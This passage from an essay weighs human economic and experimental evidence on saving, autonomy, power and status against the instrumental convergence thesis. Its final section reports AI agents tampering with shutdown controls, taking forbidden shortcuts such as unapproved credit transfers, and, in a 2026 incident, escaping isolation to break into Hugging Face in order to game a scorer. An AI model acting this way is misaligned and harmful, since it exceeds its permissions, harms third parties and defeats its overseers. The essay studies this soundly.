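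One motive in the European survey, saving to buy financial assets, comes close to accumulation for its own sake. Fewer than a tenth of households named it, but of all the motives it was associated with the largest difference in wealth. Horioka and Ventura caution against reading much into this, because buying shares isn't an ultimate use for money. The motive is relevant here for the same reason, since some of these households may want wealth as such, though others may not have decided what to spend it on.

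A more basic limit of the first test is that the motives in a survey are seldom final goals. The parent, the painter and the campaigner may all save for old age because they have human bodies and expect to stop working. The thesis concerns agents whose final goals vary far more than those of people, who all need food, shelter and medical care.

### The people who don't save

In the Syracuse figures, only about one American family in 25 said it did not save. Yet RegReport's *Inflation, Prices Remain a Top Concern in U.S. Households, Fed Says* (2025) reports that 51 per cent of adults in 2024 had spent less than their income in the previous month, so about half had not. In Europe, 47.6 per cent of the full sample named no motive for saving, mainly because the survey asked only households that had saved in the past year. Going a month or a year without saving doesn't mean someone never saves,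 but it does show that "people save" is too simple a description.

Many of them may have little choice. Pew noted that many people in its discussions seemed to lack the means to think beyond everyday needs. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) describes a growing group of families that appear to be under financial stress. Almost 20 per cent of families reported overdue loan payments in 2025, up from about 12 per cent in 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *US Families' Income Uncertainty Reaches Record 37% Despite More Normal Recent Earnings* (2026). A family that can't pay this month's bills gives up a great deal by saving. In the terms used for Bostrom's definition, the money would help later ($\Delta>0$), but the cost $c$ of saving it is larger.

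The same article reports that a record 37 per cent of families said they had no good idea of their income for the following year. Yet the median bank balance fell by 6 per cent after inflation between 2022 and 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Have $62,900 in Cash on Average* (2026). This is harder to reconcile with saving as a precaution, because people who hold money against surprises should hold more of it when their incomes are more uncertain. Horioka and Ventura did not find more precautionary saving in recessions either. They also note that such saving tends to be important in economists' theories but not very large when measured.

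Neither finding is decisive. The families with the most uncertain incomes may not be the ones whose balances fell, and a recession makes it harder to save just when people have the most reason to. Still, anyone who cites rainy-day funds as evidence for the thesis has to count these results as weak evidence against it.

### When households stop

According to KCCU's *How Much Money Should You Save for a Rainy Day* (2012), people at every income level in the American survey published that year also said they needed an emergency fund of between 9 and 14 per cent of a year's income, or a bit more than a month's pay. So people have an idea of how much is enough, at least for this purpose.

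Actual balances are close to that figure. In 2025, the median family with a bank account had $8,200 in it, about 10 per cent of the previous year's median family income of $82,200. The match is partly luck, because the median balance and the median income may belong to different families, and some of the money in the account will go on next week's groceries. The question was also about emergencies, so the answers don't show whether people stop saving altogether once they have the fund.

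Pensions give a better test. If people save for old age because they will need the money, they should save less where the state will provide it. Horioka and Ventura repeated their analysis for the 12 countries in their sample whose public pensions replace a larger than average part of a worker's former earnings. In those countries, 47.2 per cent of households were saving for retirement, close to the 48.1 per cent in the whole sample, but retirement accounted for only 39.3 per cent of their wealth, compared with 50.3 per cent. The gap between the 12 countries and the others is probably larger, because the whole sample includes the 12. Precautionary saving was similarly lower in countries with generous public health systems.

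We would expect this of people who save for a purpose, since they still need to put something aside for old age, but less. A simple inherited want for wealth would give them no reason to save less for retirement when the government promised them a pension. Norms and institutions are better explanations, because countries with generous pensions may also have different attitudes to thrift, and the contributions that pay for the pensions leave workers with less to save. Households also didn't move between pension systems at random. So the pattern favours the thesis over an inherited want by a fair margin, perhaps a ratio of about 4, as in the example, but over norms and institutions by much less.

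Richer families' savings are harder to reconcile with the idea that people stop when they have enough. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022* (Aladangady, Bricker and colleagues, 2023) gives the median income and median net worth (everything a family owns minus its debts) of families at different income levels. Dividing net worth by income shows roughly how many years' income each group has saved. The result is about 0.6 years for the fifth of families with the lowest usual incomes, 2.2 for the middle fifth and 6.8 for the highest tenth. If everyone just wanted a cushion in proportion to their income, these numbers would be about the same.

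Some of the increase comes from houses and shares that have risen in value, and nearly half of the families in the top tenth own a private business. Wealthier people may also have more ambitious plans for their money. Bostrom mentioned status as a motive for accumulating more than one needs, and wanting status could keep someone earning long after her pension was secure. But the figures are also consistent with many people saving because they like being rich.

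Retirement should be the clearest case, because people who have saved for old age can finally spend the money. A household that wanted nothing else from its savings and knew exactly how long its members would live would plan to run out on the last day. In 2022, American families headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median net worth of $335,600, 18 per cent less than families headed by someone aged 65 to 74. Three years later, the oldest group was the richest of all, with a median of $504,000, as CBS News reported in *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.*

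These surveys compare different people at one moment instead of following the same people as they age. Rising share prices made many families wealthier between the two surveys. Richer people also tend to live longer, so the oldest group has lost more of its poorer members. The figures therefore don't show that any particular couple kept saving, but they do suggest that many older people are in no danger of running out of money.

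Careful planning can also leave people with a large balance late in life. Suppose a widow of 75 has $400,000 and can't rule out living to 100. If, ignoring interest, she spends $16,000 a year and dies at 85, she leaves $240,000, although she had planned a use for every dollar. Others mean to leave the money to their children. Horioka and Ventura found that the share of wealth meant for bequests rises with age. To show that retirees hold on to money for its own sake, researchers would want to follow people who had no heirs they cared about and were well insured against illness and long life, and find that they still wouldn't spend it.

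Lottery prizes also test this prediction, because they suddenly make further earnings less useful. Suppose a worker's satisfaction from spending $x$ a year is $x/(x+50{,}000)$, the same kind of curve as the rich family's. A salary of $50,000 raises it from 0 to 0.5. After she wins a prize that pays $100,000 a year, the same salary raises it only from 0.67 to 0.75. If she dislikes her job by 0.2 on this scale, she should work before the win and quit after it. Lottery winners do tend to work less, but usually only a little less. This is some evidence against the view that people want as much money as they can get. It doesn't prove that winners had worked only for what the money would buy, because many keep their jobs, and a job also provides colleagues and something to do.

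### When acquiring gets cheaper

The thesis is about how much people end up with, so the third test should measure that rather than their effort, which may fall when the price does. Someone with a fixed target of $100,000 in twenty years has to save about $4,100 a year at 2 per cent interest, but only about $3,000 at 5 per cent. Higher interest makes saving more rewarding, yet she saves less each year and still ends up with $100,000.

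Working hours raise the same difficulty. People in rich countries work shorter hours on average than people in poor ones, although an hour's work buys them much more. Higher pay can let them earn more while working less. A worker who goes from 45 hours a week at $20 an hour to 35 hours at $40 raises her weekly income from $900 to $1,400 and has ten more hours for painting or her children. Shorter hours count against an appetite for money that overrides everything else, but they are hardly evidence that people neglect resources, since free time is also useful for a wide range of goals.

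People do pass up some money that would take little effort to get. In September 2026, the average American savings account paid 0.37 per cent interest and the average interest-bearing checking account 0.07 per cent, while prices had risen by 3.7 per cent over the year. IBTimes UK calculated that $10,000 would earn about $7 a year at 0.07 per cent and about $355 at 3.55 per cent. Few people would need more than an afternoon to switch, and the extra $348 would help with almost anything they wanted. The averages don't show how many people knowingly turn down a better account. But people who know about one and still leave their money in a poor account for years come close to fitting a prediction that the table listed as counting against gathering, that capable agents regularly pass up all-purpose means that are easy to get.

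One could reply that such people are inattentive, and that the thesis concerns agents clever enough to notice what would help them. This reply is fair as long as "inattentive" means more than "didn't do what the thesis predicted" and leads to a further prediction, such as that people will move their money once they have more of it or once someone shows them the difference.

Subsidies also make saving cheaper, and fewer than a tenth of European savers said they were saving to profit from a subsidy. This is weak evidence of how saving responds to price, because some households may have had no subsidy to claim, and others may have saved more because of one but thought of the money as their pension.

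### Qualifications and contacts

A university degree is useful to people with very different plans. In the American survey for 2022, families headed by someone with a college degree had a median income of $117,800, compared with $53,000 for those headed by someone with only a high-school diploma. Their median net worth was more than four times as large. The degree doesn't account for the whole gap, because people who go to college often had richer parents or better school results. Even if it did, the gap would show only that degrees are useful, which would support what Thorstad calls Goal Realization. It would leave Goal Pursuit open, because people might study for other reasons.

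A qualification that adds $10,000 a year is worth $400,000 to someone with forty years of work ahead and $50,000 to someone with five, so people who study for the money should do it young. Most people do study young, but some may do so because their friends did, or because schools and universities are set up for the young. Age alone can't separate these explanations. Bostrom also gives the example of a sea squirt that digests its own brain, but that doesn't show how people decide when to stop studying.

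The evidence on contacts, by contrast, comes from experiments. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used experiments on LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature, which recommends new connections to members of the professional network. The experiments randomly varied how many weak ties, meaning connections to distant acquaintances, appeared in the networks of more than 20 million people. Over five years, members formed 2 billion new ties and took up 600,000 new jobs. Weaker ties helped people move to new jobs, but only up to a point. The most useful connections fell between close friends and near-strangers.

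Because LinkedIn randomly varied the recommendations people saw, this is much better evidence of usefulness than the income gap between graduates and others. It also bears on the third test. A recommendation saves a member from having to find a contact, and when LinkedIn changed its recommendations, the ties people formed changed too. But accepting a suggestion takes one click, and people may do it out of politeness or because the site keeps prompting them. A platform that profits from connections is also an institution that makes people network. The experiments would be better evidence about motives if members looking for work, or expecting to need it soon, accepted more of the useful connections than members settled in their jobs.

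### Old facts and flexible predictions

People saved money long before Omohundro and Bostrom published their arguments, and Bostrom discusses human accumulation in the same paper that sets out the thesis. Philosophers use the term "problem of old evidence" for the question of whether a theory can gain support from facts its author already knew. Mercury's orbit is a standard example in favor. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed when Einstein showed, in 1915, that general relativity gives the missing amount. Physicists count this as strong support, largely because Einstein could not have adjusted anything in the theory to make the number come out right.

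The instrumental convergence thesis is much looser. Anyone listing means useful for many goals could have started with what people around them pursue, and then the fact that people pursue those things wouldn't confirm the thesis. The pension finding is less open to this suspicion, since neither Omohundro nor Bostrom needed it for their lists. But they don't deserve particular credit for it, because economists had long modelled households as planning over a lifetime, saving while they earn and spending the savings when they retire, and Horioka and Ventura set out to test that model. The thesis shares the model's central assumption, that agents choose means with their goals in view. The pension result supports that assumption for people, but it isn't direct evidence about other kinds of agent.

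The other worry is that defenders can explain any result. If a family saves, they can say money is useful for many goals; if it doesn't, they can say saving required too much sacrifice or served no purpose. Assigning probabilities prevents this, because the probabilities of saving and not saving must add up to 1. In the example, the probability of widespread saving was 0.95 under the thesis, so the probability of its absence was only 0.05, compared with 0.10 under the rival. Discovering that few people save would therefore cut someone's confidence in the thesis from 50 per cent to 33, while discovering widespread saving would raise it only to about 51.

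To hold defenders to this, we have to establish what people want, what they know and what they would give up by saving, before we look at what they do. Suppose the painter says in January that she wants a year's rent so that she can stop teaching and finish her canvases. If money is only a means for her, she should save until she has the rent and then go back to painting. If she goes on teaching until she has twice as much, with no new plan for it, the prediction has failed, and defenders should not explain the failure away by inventing a plan for her afterwards. *The Interplay of Financial Safety Nets, Long-Term Goals, and Saving Habits* takes a modest step in this direction. This 2025 study used the 2022 American survey to examine how families' long-term goals connect their safety nets with their saving habits.

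Strong evidence against the thesis in humans would come from people who had real choices. Suppose researchers offered randomly chosen adults something useful at almost no cost, such as a better savings account or a free course in a skill that employers want, and made sure they understood it and had the time. If most of them turned it down regardless of their plans, it would be hard to maintain that capable agents tend to gather all-purpose means. It would also count against the thesis if a government raised pensions for randomly chosen workers and they kept saving as much for retirement as before, or if people kept accumulating money they agreed they had no further use for. In those last two cases people would still be gathering resources, but usefulness would not explain why.

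## What surveys and experiments show about status and control

People save and study whether or not they want to rule anyone, so we can't infer from their savings whether they would also like to decide what others do. Asking them directly is of limited help, because jobs that give control over others also have other attractions and drawbacks. Suppose a survey asks a painter whether she would like to run the town's gallery. The job comes with a salary, a good name among painters, freedom to set her own hours and the final say over whose work goes on the walls. She might say yes because she wants any of these, or say no because she dreads the paperwork, even if she would love to choose the pictures. Surveys of how many people want to manage others or hold political office have the same weakness, so their results don't show how many people enjoy control over others.

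*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1938 distinction between wanting power as a means and wanting it as an end. Someone who wants power as a means first wants something else, such as a new law, and enters politics to get it. Someone who wants it as an end adopts whichever programme is most likely to bring power. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts only the first kind of politician. The existence of the second kind is evidence about human tastes, but offers very little evidence about intelligent agents in general.

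To test whether people value control for itself or for its benefits, economists have run experiments in which control brings no benefit and observed who still pays for it.

### Paying to make one's own choices

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure how much people value the right to decide, beyond what they can gain by using it. A large majority of their subjects valued it beyond those gains. But the subjects' decisions affected another person's earnings as well as their own. The researchers acknowledged that a subject might have kept the right because she enjoyed affecting someone else, or because she disliked having someone else affect her.

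*Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, looked at the second motive on its own. Each subject first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, and the experimenters adjusted the top prize of the other until the subject liked both equally. She could then pick one herself or let another person pick for her, and the experimenters varied how much it would cost her to pick.

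Because she likes both lotteries equally, picking is no use to her as a means. If $d$ is the value she places on making the choice and $p$ is its price, she chooses for herself when

$$d>p$$

Someone who cares only about the lotteries has $d=0$ and won't pay anything to choose. Some prices were negative, so the subject would receive a bonus for choosing. A subject who turned down the bonus had $d<0$.

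Freundt and colleagues recruited 1,422 people online and found that 53.8 per cent would pay to choose between lotteries themselves rather than let another person choose. Another 27.1 per cent would give up money to have the other person choose, and 19.1 per cent wouldn't pay either way. On average, people would pay 5 per cent of what the lotteries were worth. The result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with university students. When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average price fell by half, although 46.7 per cent of subjects would still pay. So people seem willing to pay partly to keep another person from deciding for them and partly to have the choice at all.

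Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found a preference for choice autonomy widespread in all nine countries they studied, though much stronger in some than in others. For *Freedom counts* (2025), researchers asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of opportunities as onlookers with no stake of their own. An overwhelming majority attached some value to freedom for its own sake, and most judged how much freedom a set offered by the number of options in it.

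I think these results count slightly against using people as evidence for the thesis, even though it predicts that agents will keep their options open. The agents in Turner and colleagues' model value a larger set of options only because its best option may be better. They would pay nothing to choose between two lotteries they liked equally. More than half of the subjects did pay, so they value choosing for its own sake, on top of any practical reasons. When such people keep their options open in ordinary life, that preference may explain part of what they do, just as the inherited desire for resources that Pinker describes might explain part of their saving.

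The taste for choosing may be a habit. Choosing for yourself usually gets you something closer to what you want, and people may keep doing it in the occasional case where it doesn't. The motive would then have an instrumental origin, either in each person's experience or in evolution. But the thesis says that intelligent agents work out what a choice will get them, and the person paying to choose isn't doing that.

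### Paying to decide for others

In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) paired people who each stood to receive $12.30. One member of each pair could give up part of her money, at prices of up to $2, for the right to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30, though she gained nothing by doing so.

Some people might pay for power because they care what the other person ends up with. To identify them, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered each buyer the payments she had chosen as a fixed package. A buyer who cared about the outcome should still want the package, but one who had paid because she enjoyed choosing should now keep her money. About 28 per cent of subjects valued power and showed no concern for the outcome, and the share who valued power rises to about 36 per cent if it includes those who cared about both. About 47 per cent behaved as if only their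 own earnings mattered.

In further versions of the game, hardly anyone bought power for its own sake when a charity replaced the other player, or when paying meant that a computer would set the other player's earnings at random. Buyers wanted to make the decision for another person, not merely to affect them.

That may explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested whether subjects in France and Japan held on to control out of a desire for independence from others, power, or self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. Pikulina and Tergiman, who cite an early version of the paper, take this to show that people won't pay for a merely probabilistic effect on others' earnings, which agrees with the results of their own random version. I find this plausible, but it suggests that a change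 in the rules can make the taste for power disappear.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let her subjects decide how much power to buy. A subject who spent $s$ dollars could change her partner's earnings by any amount $y$ in the range

$$-ds\le y\le us$$

where $d$ and $u$ varied from round to round. Suppose both are 2. A subject who spends $1 can take away up to $2 or add up to $2. If she then adds $1, she has wasted 50 cents, because she could have done the same thing for half the price.

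Subjects often wasted money this way. On average, they left unused 24 per cent of the power they bought, and 13 per cent in rounds where they could move the partner's earnings in either direction. They learned nothing new between buying the power and using it, so they weren't buying extra options as a precaution. An agent that wanted options only as a means to an end would have bought exactly what it was going to use. Gidseg made subjects pass a quiz on the rules, and the waste didn't shrink in later rounds, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

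I think boredom is a more likely explanation, since people sitting in a laboratory with little else to do may pay for something to decide. Pikulina and Tergiman's results count against this for their own game, because subjects paired with a charity were presumably just as bored and hardly paid for the chance to decide. Boredom is harder to rule out in Gidseg's experiment. Her subjects also played a version in which they could change only their partner's "points", which were worth nothing. Many of them bought as much power there as in the version with money, and it would be odd to call that a desire to rule people.

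The subjects' choices with real money are more telling. Human restraint was hard to interpret earlier because nearly everyone who tried to seize power would fail, so we couldn't tell what people would do with better odds. In Gidseg's game, success was certain and the partner couldn't retaliate. Of her 193 subjects, 24 per cent bought power at most once. Another 28 per cent bought it and never used it to lower the partner's earnings. The largest group, 37 per cent, raised the partner's earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others, and 10 per cent only ever lowered them. So nearly half lowered a stranger's earnings at least once, at a cost to themselves and for no material gain. Three of the eleven rounds allowed only reductions, but subjects could still buy no power, or buy it and leave the partner's earnings unchanged.

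The sums were small. Over all rounds, subjects who only did harm cost their partners an average of $1.11, while those who only helped added an average of 89 cents. The subjects least interested in power used it most kindly. Of those who hardly ever bought it, sixteen did so once, and all sixteen raised their partner's earnings, by $2.65 on average. Sixteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all the subjects in the study were undergraduates at the University of Arizona, most of them studying business.

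Gomez-Martinez and Herz had a much broader sample, with 300 people from each of six countries: the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They used the same two steps as the lottery experiment, but subjects chose what two strangers would earn. In one division both strangers received 2,000 points, and in the other the first received 3,000 and the second received an amount that varied by round. Once the experimenters had found two divisions that a subject liked equally, she could pay to choose between them herself or leave the choice to somebody else. They found such a pair for 1,514 of the 1,800 people.

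Of those, 41.4 per cent would pay to decide, 39.8 per cent wouldn't pay either way, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid deciding. The choice was private, so nobody could have paid to impress others. The average price was about 50 points out of 2,000, or roughly four pence. It was still 44 points among the 1,005 people whose earlier choices were perfectly consistent, which suggests the result doesn't come from badly measured preferences.

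People who would pay more to decide also put less weight on equality between the two strangers. They had a more favorable view of army rule and of strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliament, and they scored higher on a questionnaire about whether some groups should dominate others. These are correlations, and the link with equality was modest. Subjects who would let the poorer stranger lose as much as the richer one gained were willing to pay about three pence more than those who wouldn't let the poorer one lose anything. But boredom is unlikely to make people favor army rule, so the experiment probably did measure something about power over others.

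### Whether autonomy satisfies the wish for power

The lottery experiment and the experiment with two strangers used nearly the same method, so it makes sense to compare their results.

| | Choosing for oneself | Choosing for two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,422 | 1,514 |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 41.4% |
| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | 39.8% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 18.8% |
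| Average price | 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value | 2.5% of a fixed sum |

The table is weak support for the view that autonomy matters more than control over others. Its last row seems to show that people want to run their own affairs about twice as much as they want to run other people's, but the percentages are shares of different things, and the subjects were different people. More people also disliked choosing for themselves than disliked choosing for strangers. The share who would pay to make a choice minus the share who would pay to avoid it is nearly equal in the two cases, at 26.7 percentage points for one's own lotteries and 22.6 for strangers' earnings.

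Better support comes from nine psychological studies, conducted across Europe, the United States and India, of what people hope to get from a powerful position. Such a position offers influence over others, but also autonomy, because fewer people can tell its holder what to do. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more power, while experiencing it as influence had no such effect. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, but gaining influence didn't.

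M. Ena Inesi and four colleagues had earlier argued in *Power and Choice* that power over others and choice in one's own life can replace each other, because both give people a sense of personal control. According to *It's All About Control*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that research, people who lack power clamour for choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

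Suppose the painter wants to become the gallery's director, and someone offers her a grant that lets her set her own hours for ten years. If she wanted the job for the freedom, she should lose interest in it. If she wanted it so she could keep her rivals' work off the walls, she should still pursue it, because the grant doesn't help her do that. On these findings, most people are closer to the first case, and their interest in power falls once they have what it would have brought them. We looked for the same pattern when we asked whether households stop saving.

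This is the best evidence in the section that human ambition is a search for options. It is consistent with the experiments in which people paid to set strangers' earnings, because a person may give up a few pence for the pleasure of deciding something and still not want to spend her career supervising people. But the evidence only partly supports the thesis. People seem to want powerful positions largely as a means to autonomy, and many of them, as the lottery experiment showed, want autonomy for its own sake. An agent that didn't share this taste would lack one of the main human reasons for seeking power. It might have other reasons, but we couldn't learn about them from people.

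Wanting autonomy can also amount to wanting dominance if someone wants enough of it. Everyone can be free of an overbearing boss at the same time, but a mayor who wants to be free of courts, voters and the press wants unchecked use of the power a mayor already has over people, which is dominance. Russell's coffee robot has no goal of influencing anyone, yet it would disable the person who could switch it off. Most people want far less autonomy than this. The experiments don't show how much they want, because the most any subject could escape was another person's choice of lottery.

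### Status and rivalry

A wish for status is harder to classify as harmless, because a person can rise in rank only if others fall. If the painter rises from fifth to second among the town's painters, three others each drop a place. They have lost something they may have cared about, even if she never gave any of them an order.

Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the psychological research in 2015 and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive.

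How much harm people do in seeking status depends on how they seek it. In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained prestige as a result of how people learn from one another. A beginner gives a skilled hunter or painter respect and attention in return for being near them, so the expert gains rank while the beginner learns the skill. Intimidation works by fear, and the person who gives way gets only safety. In 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues found that when strangers solved a problem together in small groups, both the members others found intimidating and those they considered skilled gained influence. People can therefore gain status through skill rather than by ruling others, but we can't assume they will.

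People can also choose among many rankings. The town's fifth-best painter may be the best tenor in the choir, and a town with more clubs has more first places. This reduces the rivalry but doesn't remove it, because nearly everyone cares about some rankings, such as wealth.

Rivalry also changes what it takes to satisfy someone. If the painter wants a year's rent, she can stop saving when she has it. If she wants to have more than her sister, her target moves every time her sister puts money aside, and if the sister feels the same way, neither can stop first. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be each sister's chance of being ahead. Leaving out ties,

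$$v_1+v_2=1$$

whatever they do. No bargain between them and no rise in the town's prosperity can increase both numbers. Of the four restraints that keep people from trying to dominate others, satisfied wants and gains from trade therefore do little work where people want rank. That leaves poor odds and scruples. Bostrom mentioned status among the reasons why people pile up more than they need, and here his remark has some bite, since a want of this kind has no natural stopping point even in people whose other wants are modest.

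Status is also useful. An admired painter sells more paintings and gets her calls returned, so even an agent with no vanity would have some reason to seek status among people who pay attention to rank. If people want status only as a means, they should lose interest in it when nobody's good opinion can do anything for them. I know of no experiment that settles whether they do.

Gidseg came close to testing whether people buy power partly to be known as powerful. She told some subjects that their partner would see the instructions and exactly what they had done. Other subjects' partners would learn only that somebody in another experiment had influenced their earnings. If being known as powerful matters, the first group should have bought more power, but Gidseg found no significant difference. However, with about 60 subjects in each group, she could have missed a moderate difference, and subjects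 gain little reputation from being known to an anonymous student in a later session.

An older experiment that Gidseg describes shows people caring what strangers think of them. Subjects decided how to divide $10 with another person. They could then leave with $9 instead, in which case the other person got nothing and didn't learn about the game. Fewer subjects left when the other person wasn't going to learn about the game anyway. So some people gave up a dollar to avoid being known as the one who had decided. Holding power can therefore conflict with being well regarded by others.

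In several experiments that Pikulina and Tergiman mention, people sacrificed some of their own earnings to destroy other people's money. That looks like competition for rank, because someone who gives up $1 to destroy $3 of yours has moved up relative to you. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that some of these people enjoy deciding what others get and had no kind option available. Gidseg's subjects did have kind options in most rounds, and only one in ten used their power exclusively to do harm. If they had cared mainly about rank, many more should have reduced their partners' earnings. But few people care whether they earn more than a stranger they will never meet. The rivals who matter to the painter are the artists whose work hangs next to hers, so this result may not show how much people care about rank among rivals they know.

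## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Researchers can now directly test some of the predictions that Omohundro and Bostrom made about AI systems. A language model can work as an agent, issuing commands on a computer, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An experimenter can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how experimenters in early tests often measured power-seeking by stand-ins such as evading human control. Agents playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board, especially when told they couldn't win by normal play. Models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note that unclear instructions may explain much of the shutdown result.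 They count the benchmark from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, among the more direct tests of instrumental goals, but say such tests often cover only one kind of behaviour or put special pressure on the model.

### Shortcuts at work

To avoid these problems, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents seven ordinary office jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent trying to keep a cloud service within its budget could scale the service down and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another job, the agent could get computing time through an account it had no right to use. Elsewhere, it could tamper with controls that were about to shut something down. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to find it in the files and tools.

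Ten models did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the number of shortcuts in each condition, calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
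|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| As baseline, but with a vague rule | 14 |
| As baseline, but with success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

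Such evidence was hard to find for households, because researchers can't easily make a family's money useless and see whether the family stops saving. Here they did the equivalent, and the figure fell from 17 to 1. Agents that simply liked taking things would have kept taking them. However, the figures combine all seven shortcuts, only some of which involve resources. The job about computing time was one of four that together produced just 13 shortcuts.

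Even with permission, the agents left a useful shortcut alone more than nine times out of ten. They had little to gain from it. Let $w$ be the value of finishing the job, $s$ the chance of finishing by the shortcut, $o$ the chance by the official route, and $c$ the agent's reluctance to use the shortcut. Taking it makes sense only if

$$w(s-o)>c$$

When the official route was open, agents succeeded through it in 95.7 per cent of runs, so $s-o$ could hardly exceed 0.04. This also explains why calling success critical made no difference, since that raises $w$, which multiplies a number close to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that agents ignore stakes, and a better test would raise the stakes after blocking the official route.

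Blocking that route brings $o$ to zero, and shortcuts rose from 4 runs to 37 of 210. In one of the 37, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, facing the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. Agents took no shortcut in the other 173 blocked runs, but some of them may have lacked the skill to get round the block. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced the most shortcuts, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy cut that to 4, as did adding an approved way to report being stuck.

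*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 maintenance tasks. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. In half the runs, the prompt included a threat to terminate any agent that passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent. The judge also scored resource acquisition separately, and it averaged 0.87 per cent before correction.

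The threat alone didn't increase power-seeking. The uncorrected rate was 1 per cent with the threat and 2 per cent without any added pressure. When the researchers used the prompt to openly tell a model to acquire extra privileges and persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged all 40 runs. So the judge could recognise blatant cases, but we can't infer from this how many subtle ones it missed. The researchers had also tuned the judge to ignore needless use of administrator privileges where that was standard practice.

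Neither study provides much evidence about power over people. Azarm and colleagues separate acquiring resources from self-preservation, concealment and other behaviour, but none of their categories concerns getting people to do things. The office jobs had no live users. Dominance requires both escaping checks and controlling others, and an agent that disables its off switch does only the first.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

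In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test tells an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and some private data.

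METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning that the models wrote out. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

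The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents took access and information to help them pass a test, and harmed Hugging Face in doing so. METR's findings about their motives don't suggest that they wanted to rule anyone.

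Apart from the subject of the test, this is close to Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other people's computers to win more games. The robot's theft would have helped it, but the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had found its flag. An agent can therefore pursue something useless because it mistakenly believes it will help, and it can also leave something useful alone.

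OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. This behavior matches the gathering prediction, which says that agents will collect generally useful resources before they have a use for them.

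The agents also influenced one another. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Recruiters pressed other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, and several agreed. The coordinators relied on persuasion, which let some agents direct the work of many but did not give them the power to override the others' wishes.

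The agents were more hesitant with people. One considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but consulted the others first and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from humans, though a few agents disguised what they were submitting to Hugging Face. No agent in the records METR searched tried to alert a human to what was going on.

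The incident fits some of Bostrom's five instrumental values much better than others. Agents sought resources, but some sacrificed their own runs, and many took on goals that other agents passed to them. An agent determined to preserve itself and its goals would have resisted both. Some of the agents that sacrificed their runs, though, thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little left to protect.

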